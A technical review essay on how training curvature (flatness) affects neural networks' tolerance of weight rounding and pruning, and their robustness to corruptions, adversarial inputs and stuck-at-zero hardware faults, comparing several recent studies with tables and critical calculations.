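The learning rate may limit the curvature of the minima that training can settle in, as it does in plain gradient descent. Along a direction with curvature h, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so training can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out curvature above 20, while lowering it to 0.01 lets the weights settle where curvature is as high as 200.

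Language models use more complicated optimisers, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the curvature directly. They did this only for their own models with 160 million weights, using the loss on 100 held-out passages of 2,048 tokens. The Hessian trace stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate decayed. The damage from rounding followed a similar pattern. The largest eigenvalue rose both early in training and during the decay. The other eigenvalues stayed small during the early rise, but all of the 25 largest increased during the decay. This supports the rounding formula, in which the trace determines the expected damage.

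The gradient term seems to matter less. Gradients usually grow near the end of training, which could also make rounding more harmful, but the damage was almost the same with AdamC, an optimiser that reduces this growth.

They also tested several ways to reduce the damage:

- **Larger learning rates.** Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave models with similar loss, but the higher rate gave less damage from rounding. A run with the seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 model showed the same pattern.
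- **Weight averaging.** Averaging the last five saved versions of a model trained at a constant rate gave a slightly worse original model than a decay did. After rounding to 3 bits, however, the averaged model had a lower loss than all the decayed ones.
- **Weight decay.** Among models with similar loss, stronger weight decay reduced the damage, but by less than a larger learning rate did.

Larger learning rates also gave a lower trace and a lower top eigenvalue. Larger weights may explain part of this, since scaling weights up lowers the curvature. GPTQ did move the weights further in these models, which suggests they were larger. But rescaling alone wouldn't change the damage from quantisation, because the rounding step grows with the weights. The damage fell, so the lower curvature must reflect more than a change of scale.

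The evidence that curvature causes the damage is still indirect, because changing the learning rate alters many properties of a network at once. The team presents the link as a hypothesis. Mechanisms found in networks with 160 million weights also may not explain the same pattern in networks with 32 billion.

### A model that lost its tolerance of 4-bit rounding

*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a much larger collapse and argues that flatness can't explain it. Armstrong took 154 public versions of the language model Pythia-160M, saved during training, rounded the weights of each to 4 bits and, separately, to 8 bits, and measured the rise in perplexity. Unlike Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, who used GPTQ, Armstrong rounded without any correction, to test how well the weights tolerate rounding by themselves.

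A 517.1% rise multiplies perplexity by 6.171, which adds ln 6.171 ≈ 1.82 to the loss. The last column is the 4-bit rise in loss divided by the 8-bit rise. Armstrong doesn't make this calculation.

| Training step | Learning rate, share of maximum | Original perplexity | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 8 bits | Ratio of rises in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 57% | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% | 98 |
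| 83,000 | 44% | 34.4 | 19.1% | 0.11% | 159 |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% | 193 |
| 120,000 | 16% | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% | 170 |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% | 231 |

The original model reached its best perplexity, 33.4, at step 77,000, and the damage began to accelerate soon afterwards. Armstrong concludes that the trigger is continued training after the model has stopped improving, since the learning rate was still about half its maximum.

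The learning rate fell throughout the period, so the data can't separate its effect from this explanation. The 4-bit loss rose fastest at the end, when the learning rate was lowest. It grew by about 0.038 per thousand steps after step 120,000, compared with about 0.012 between steps 83,000 and 100,000. Pythia-160M may also be unusual, because its original perplexity got worse as its learning rate fell, while Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the opposite in their own models of this size.

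An experiment with different learning-rate schedules doesn't settle the matter. Armstrong continued training from step 70,000 for 30,000 steps, but used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of about two million. With the original schedule, the 4-bit gap reached only 12.3%, compared with 47.0% in the original run, so the experiment didn't reproduce the collapse. Repeatedly raising the learning rate to its maximum and letting it fall again gave a gap of 16.7%. Short bursts at five times the maximum lowered the gap to an average of 5.3% between bursts, but the model's perplexity before rounding ended at 76.0 instead of 44.0, so the model was worse overall even though rounding harmed it less.

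### Did flatness fail?

Armstrong writes that a model can have a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about zero and still suffer catastrophic damage at 4 bits. The claim in the paper's title is based on this statement, but the statement appears only in the discussion of earlier work, and the paper gives no curvature measurements or method for making them. The largest eigenvalue would also be the wrong measure, because the damage from random rounding errors depends on the trace, which can be large even when the largest eigenvalue is close to zero. In a model with 160 million weights, an average curvature of 0.001 gives a trace of 160,000.

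The rounding formula predicts that 4-bit rounding will raise the loss much more than 8-bit rounding in any network. This seems to weaken Armstrong's second argument, that the cause must be something specific to a grid with 16 values because 8-bit rounding stayed harmless. Suppose the weights in a group run from −m to m, and m is also the largest size in their row. Armstrong's 4-bit step is then 2m/15 and the 8-bit step is m/127. The 4-bit step is 16.9 times larger, so the expected rise in loss is about 287 times larger.

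At the end of training, the actual rises in loss were 1.82 at 4 bits and 0.0079 at 8 bits, a ratio of about 231. The predicted ratio is lower than 287 when the weights in a group cover a narrower range than their row, so 231 is plausible. The 4-bit and 8-bit results may therefore differ only in degree. The 8-bit model's rise in loss also grew about sevenfold after step 70,000.

This calculation is only a rough check. A loss increase of 1.82 is far too large for the expansion behind the formula to be reliable, so the close match could be partly a coincidence. Under the formula, the 4-bit and 8-bit increases should also grow by the same factor if the grids keep the same proportions, but the 4-bit increase grew about 17-fold and the 8-bit increase sevenfold. Armstrong's description also leaves it unclear whether a group lies within one row or spans all rows. If it spans all rows, the predicted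 ratio could be higher than 287.

Armstrong's measurements rule out the explanation that a few extreme weights stretched the grid. If they had, the excess kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few values are far from the rest, should have risen as the damage grew. Instead, it peaked at 27.9 around step 87,000 and fell to 3.3 by the end.

Armstrong suggests instead that the weights drifted to positions between the values on the 4-bit grid. This effect seems too weak to explain the 17-fold rise in the 4-bit loss unless the rounding errors also became strongly correlated. If the errors are evenly spread, the average squared error is s²/12, where s is the spacing between grid values. The worst position for a weight is exactly halfway between two grid values, where the squared error is s²/4, so moving every weight there would only triple the average.

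Rising curvature is a more likely explanation. Researchers could test it directly on the public Pythia checkpoints by measuring the Hessian trace and the 8-bit rounding step at training steps 70,000 and 143,000. The formula is most reliable at 8 bits. If curvature caused the damage, the trace times the squared rounding step should have grown about sevenfold between those checkpoints, as the 8-bit loss did.

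## Can one network be accurate, robust and compressed at once?

Flatness can reduce the accuracy a network loses when it is compressed, but the compressed network can still become less robust even if it stays accurate on ordinary images. Robustness can mean resistance to adversarial examples, which are designed to fool the network, or to *corruptions* such as noise, blur and fog, which are not. A network can resist one kind and fail on the other.

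### Equally flat but not equally robust

A single linear unit illustrates how the goals conflict. Suppose it outputs v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both fit this example exactly and give the same Hessian.

| Measure | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in loss after deleting the smaller weight | 0.125 | 0 |
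| Average rise in loss after deleting a random weight | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Largest change in output, total input change of 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.1 |
| Largest change in output, each input changed by up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weights (1, 0) are ideal for pruning because the smaller one is already zero. But the whole output then depends on one weight and one input, so random faults do twice as much damage on average as in the other setting. An attacker can also move the output further than in the other setting when the total length of the input change is limited. If the limit applies to each input separately, the two settings are equally vulnerable.

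Flatness can't show whether one network can meet all three goals, because the goals involve different perturbations. Pruning and rounding each move the weights in a specific direction, faults delete weights at random, and an adversarial attack amounts to changing the first-layer weights separately for each image. The relevant loss also differs, because compression methods are usually designed to preserve the average ordinary loss, while adversarial robustness depends on the robust loss. A training method can therefore reduce one kind of sensitivity while leaving another unchanged or increasing it.

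Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied this conflict in larger networks. They describe a weight matrix W by its *singular values*, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix is easy to compress if a few of these values dominate. Suppose the k largest of h singular values make up all but a fraction ε of their sum, and the smallest of those k is 1 − β times the largest. Then

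‖W‖ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The proof is short. The k-th value is at most the average of the top k, which is 1 − ε times the total divided by k, and the total is at most √h·‖W‖_F.

For a fixed ‖W‖_F, the limit on how far W can stretch an input change rises as fewer singular values dominate. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has the same ‖W‖_F as one with singular values of 2, 0, 0 and 0, but the second can stretch an input change twice as far.

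A higher limit on sensitivity doesn't prove that a network is more sensitive, so the experiments matter more than the limit. Barsbey and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with ‖W‖_F held fixed and a penalty that favoured a few dominant directions. A stronger penalty made the network easier to compress but sharply lowered its accuracy under attack. The attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant directions. The same trade-off appeared in larger convolutional networks and transformers, and it persisted under adversarial training. When ResNet18 was adversarially trained, the version prepared for compression never exceeded the ordinary version's unpruned accuracy, but it was considerably more accurate than the ordinary version after many filters were removed from both.

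*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view. It relies on an upper limit on the network's sensitivity to input changes, which falls as pruning removes weights. But a network's actual sensitivity can rise while such a limit falls. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] stretches every vector by a factor of 1.41. Deleting the −1 raises the largest stretch to 1.62, because that weight had been cancelling part of the signal.

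### Pruned networks on corrupted images

Bair, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, adapted SAM to the removal of whole channels, or filters. Their method, AdaSAP, has three stages:

1. Train with a separate perturbation radius for each channel, from 0.01 for the most important channel to 2.0 for the least important. This should flatten the loss most around the channels that are likely to go.
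2. Continue this training while removing the channels with the smallest weights.
3. Fine-tune what remains, using the same radius for every channel.

A pruned ResNet50, trained only on uncorrupted images, was tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

| Method | Size after pruning | Ordinary accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
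| No pruning | 100% | 77.3% | 42.5% |
| Smallest channels removed | 76% | 77.3% | 40.7% |
| AdaSAP | 77% | 78.3% | 43.2% |
| Smallest channels removed | 44% | 76.8% | 39.3% |
| AdaSAP | 40% | 77.3% | 41.2% |
| Smallest channels removed | 20% | 73.8% | 35.3% |
| AdaSAP | 20% | 74.6% | 37.3% |

Cutting the network to a fifth of its size by removing the smallest channels lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points on ordinary images and 7.2 on corrupted ones. AdaSAP reduced these losses to 2.7 and 5.2 points but took about twice as long to train. At 77% of the original size, the AdaSAP network was more accurate than the unpruned one on both kinds of image, but the unpruned network was trained without a flatness method, and using one might have improved it too.

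Using the same radius for every channel, instead of varying it, lowered corrupted accuracy at the smallest size by only 0.6 points, to 36.7%. Flatness seems to matter more during pruning than afterwards. In a version of AdaSAP that prunes for speed, the largest Hessian eigenvalue just after pruning was 16.8, compared with 93.8 for ordinary training. After fine-tuning, the values were 7.7 and 8.2.

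*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) increases the perturbation radius as pruning proceeds. It uses the version of SAM that lets large weights move further, and multiplies the radius by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the fraction of weights deleted. At 90% this makes the radius 3.2 times larger. This is meant to keep the average change per original weight constant, counting the change in deleted weights as zero. But if the perturbation is spread evenly over the surviving weights, a fixed radius already moves each one about three times as far as before pruning, and the larger radius moves it ten times as far. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether the average should include deleted weights.

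After the method deleted 90% of its weights, a ResNet50 scored 82.8% on a 100-class version of ImageNet and 43.2% on corrupted images, compared with 82.9% and 44.6% for the unpruned network. The new radius contributed little to this result. With a fixed radius and the same pruning rule, accuracy on corrupted images was 42.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The rule for choosing which weights to delete mattered more, as it had with SAFE. Multiplying each weight's size by an estimate of its curvature gave 42.9% on corrupted images, while Optimal Brain Damage's rule, which squares the size, gave 39.6%.

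He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, argue that flatness in the weights may not survive pruning, because deleting connections is an abrupt change. Their method, C-SAM, therefore perturbs the choice of weights to delete. It freezes the weights and multiplies each one by a *mask value* between 0 and 1. Training adds random noise of up to 0.5 to the mask values and penalises any change in the predictions. It also penalises differences between predictions for original and altered images, and between predictions with the noisy masks and with the final mask, in which each value is either 0 or 1. C-SAM then deletes the weights with the lowest mask values and fine-tunes the rest.

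In the C-SAM tests, *certified accuracy* was the share of 100 test images on which the network should give the right answer for at least 99.9% of random alterations. On CIFAR-10 with corruptions, an unpruned ResNet-18 had 93.3% ordinary accuracy and 86% certified accuracy. With half the weights deleted, C-SAM reached 92.7% ordinary and 82% certified accuracy. With 70% deleted, it reached 91.8% and 67%, compared with 84.6% and 46% for a network pruned by deleting its smallest weights. All these networks had been trained on altered images, unlike AdaSAP's.

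Removing the penalty for sensitivity to mask noise lowered certified accuracy on a set of face photographs from 74% to 68%. But the test used only 100 images, so the 74% figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the evidence that flatness itself caused the gain is weak.

The main tests of AdaSAP, C-SAM and the sparsity-adjusted radius all use corruptions or other natural changes to images, so they don't show whether the pruned networks resist adversarial attacks.

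### Pruned networks under attack

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and attacked inputs for networks pruned in the same way. It builds on HARP and HYDRA, which give every weight an importance score and keep the highest-scoring weights. These methods start from an adversarially trained network, freeze its weights and adjust the scores to lower the robust loss. Before each adjustment, S2AP perturbs the scores in the most harmful direction, by up to 0.1–0.75% of the norm of each layer's scores. It then fine-tunes the remaining weights with AWP.

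The table compares HARP with and without S2AP for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks use AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255, and the corruptions have medium severity. Before pruning, the network had 81.6% ordinary accuracy and 49.4% accuracy under attack.

| Weights deleted | Ordinary, HARP | Ordinary, S2AP | Attacked, HARP | Attacked, S2AP | Corrupted, HARP | Corrupted, S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
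| 80% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| 90% | 81.6% | 82.1% | 49.5% | 50.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| 95% | 82.9% | 82.7% | 48.3% | 49.5% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 99% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 42.2% | 43.0% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

Deleting 90% of the weights did not reduce this network's accuracy on ordinary or attacked images. Adversarial training caused the large loss of ordinary accuracy. With ordinary training and the same share of weights deleted, S2AP reached 94.9% on ordinary images, almost 13 points more than the adversarially trained network. When 99% of the weights were deleted, HARP's accuracy under attack fell by seven points while its ordinary accuracy fell by less than one, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would miss most of the loss.

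Pruning reduced accuracy more on ImageNet. Pruning 90% of a ResNet50 with S2AP lowered ordinary accuracy from 60.3% to 55.0% and accuracy under attack from 36.8% to 25.6%. Results on photographed house numbers were erratic. For one wide residual network, adding S2AP to HYDRA lowered accuracy under attack by five points at 95% pruning but raised it by eleven at 99%.

AWP may account for much of S2AP's advantage. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet18 pruned by 90% had 49.6% accuracy under attack with S2AP and 49.4% with HARP alone. At 95% pruning, S2AP's choice of weights was slightly worse than HARP's, and S2AP moved ahead only after fine-tuning.

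Perturbing the weights instead of the scores while choosing which weights to delete gave results 0.6 to 2.8 points worse than no perturbation in all eight comparisons. This supports He and Chen's argument that flatness in the weights is the wrong target for that choice.

### Weights stuck at zero

Hardware faults are another kind of perturbation. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated chips with some weights permanently stuck at zero. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with and without adversarial examples, and set increasing fractions of its weights to zero at random. They also pruned adversarially trained networks by 20–80% and retrained them before adding faults.

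Adversarial training protected the network against altered inputs but made it more sensitive to faults. Without faults or pruning, it correctly classified 98.4% of ordinary images and 91.2% of PGD-attacked images. As faults accumulated, its accuracy on ordinary images began to fall sooner than the normally trained network's, and the gap became clear beyond 20% faults. Tsai and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in fully connected networks.

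Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesise that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training examples, and that faults push it back towards them. A more distant boundary should by itself leave more room for error, so this explanation works only if faults move it much further than they move the boundary of a normally trained network. They don't measure these movements.

Pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, average accuracy on ordinary images was 70% without pruning, 94% after 40% pruning and 72% after 80% pruning. The unpruned result has a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, so its average is uncertain by about 14 points. According to the paper, which weights are affected can matter as much as how many, and the results show only general directions. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate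 effect of pruning.

The same results show how much it matters which weights are removed and whether the network is retrained. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights and retraining left ordinary accuracy at 98.3%, while removing a random 80% without retraining reduced it to 12%, close to guessing.

### When lower precision helps

Rounding can improve some kinds of reliability. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten models that match images with text, such as CLIP. Some of the methods only round, while others also retrain the model. With weights and activations at 8 bits, nearly 40% of 20,160 test runs showed better calibration than the original model, and 8.5% showed both better calibration and higher accuracy.

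Among 8-bit models that lost less than 2% of their ordinary accuracy, robustness to synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur improved by 8.9% on average. Robustness to natural changes, such as sketches of familiar objects, got slightly worse. The tests covered five areas but not adversarial attacks, so the gain on corruptions does not show whether robustness to those attacks changed.

The team's explanation is that rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every component of a model's internal features. This noise obscures the weak components, which carry fine detail, but not the strong ones, which carry broad shapes. A model that relies less on fine detail is less affected when noise or blur destroys that detail, but does worse on unfamiliar images that can be recognised only by their details.

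Some of the calibration gains come from adjusting a single number that controls how confident the model is, which the team did after quantisation. This cut the average calibration error of fully quantised models to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals, which did not get the same adjustment.

Models that lost less accuracy when their weights were rounded without retraining also tended to lose less when random weights were deleted, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two losses. Bouguerra and colleagues attribute tolerance of both changes to spare capacity, which depended on the quality of the training data as well as on model size.

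Lower precision also made models rely more on misleading backgrounds. The team compared accuracy on animals in their usual surroundings and in unusual ones. Simple rounding widened the relative gap by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A method that rotates the features before rounding and then retrains the model left the gap unchanged at 8 bits but widened it by 4.0 points with 4-bit weights.
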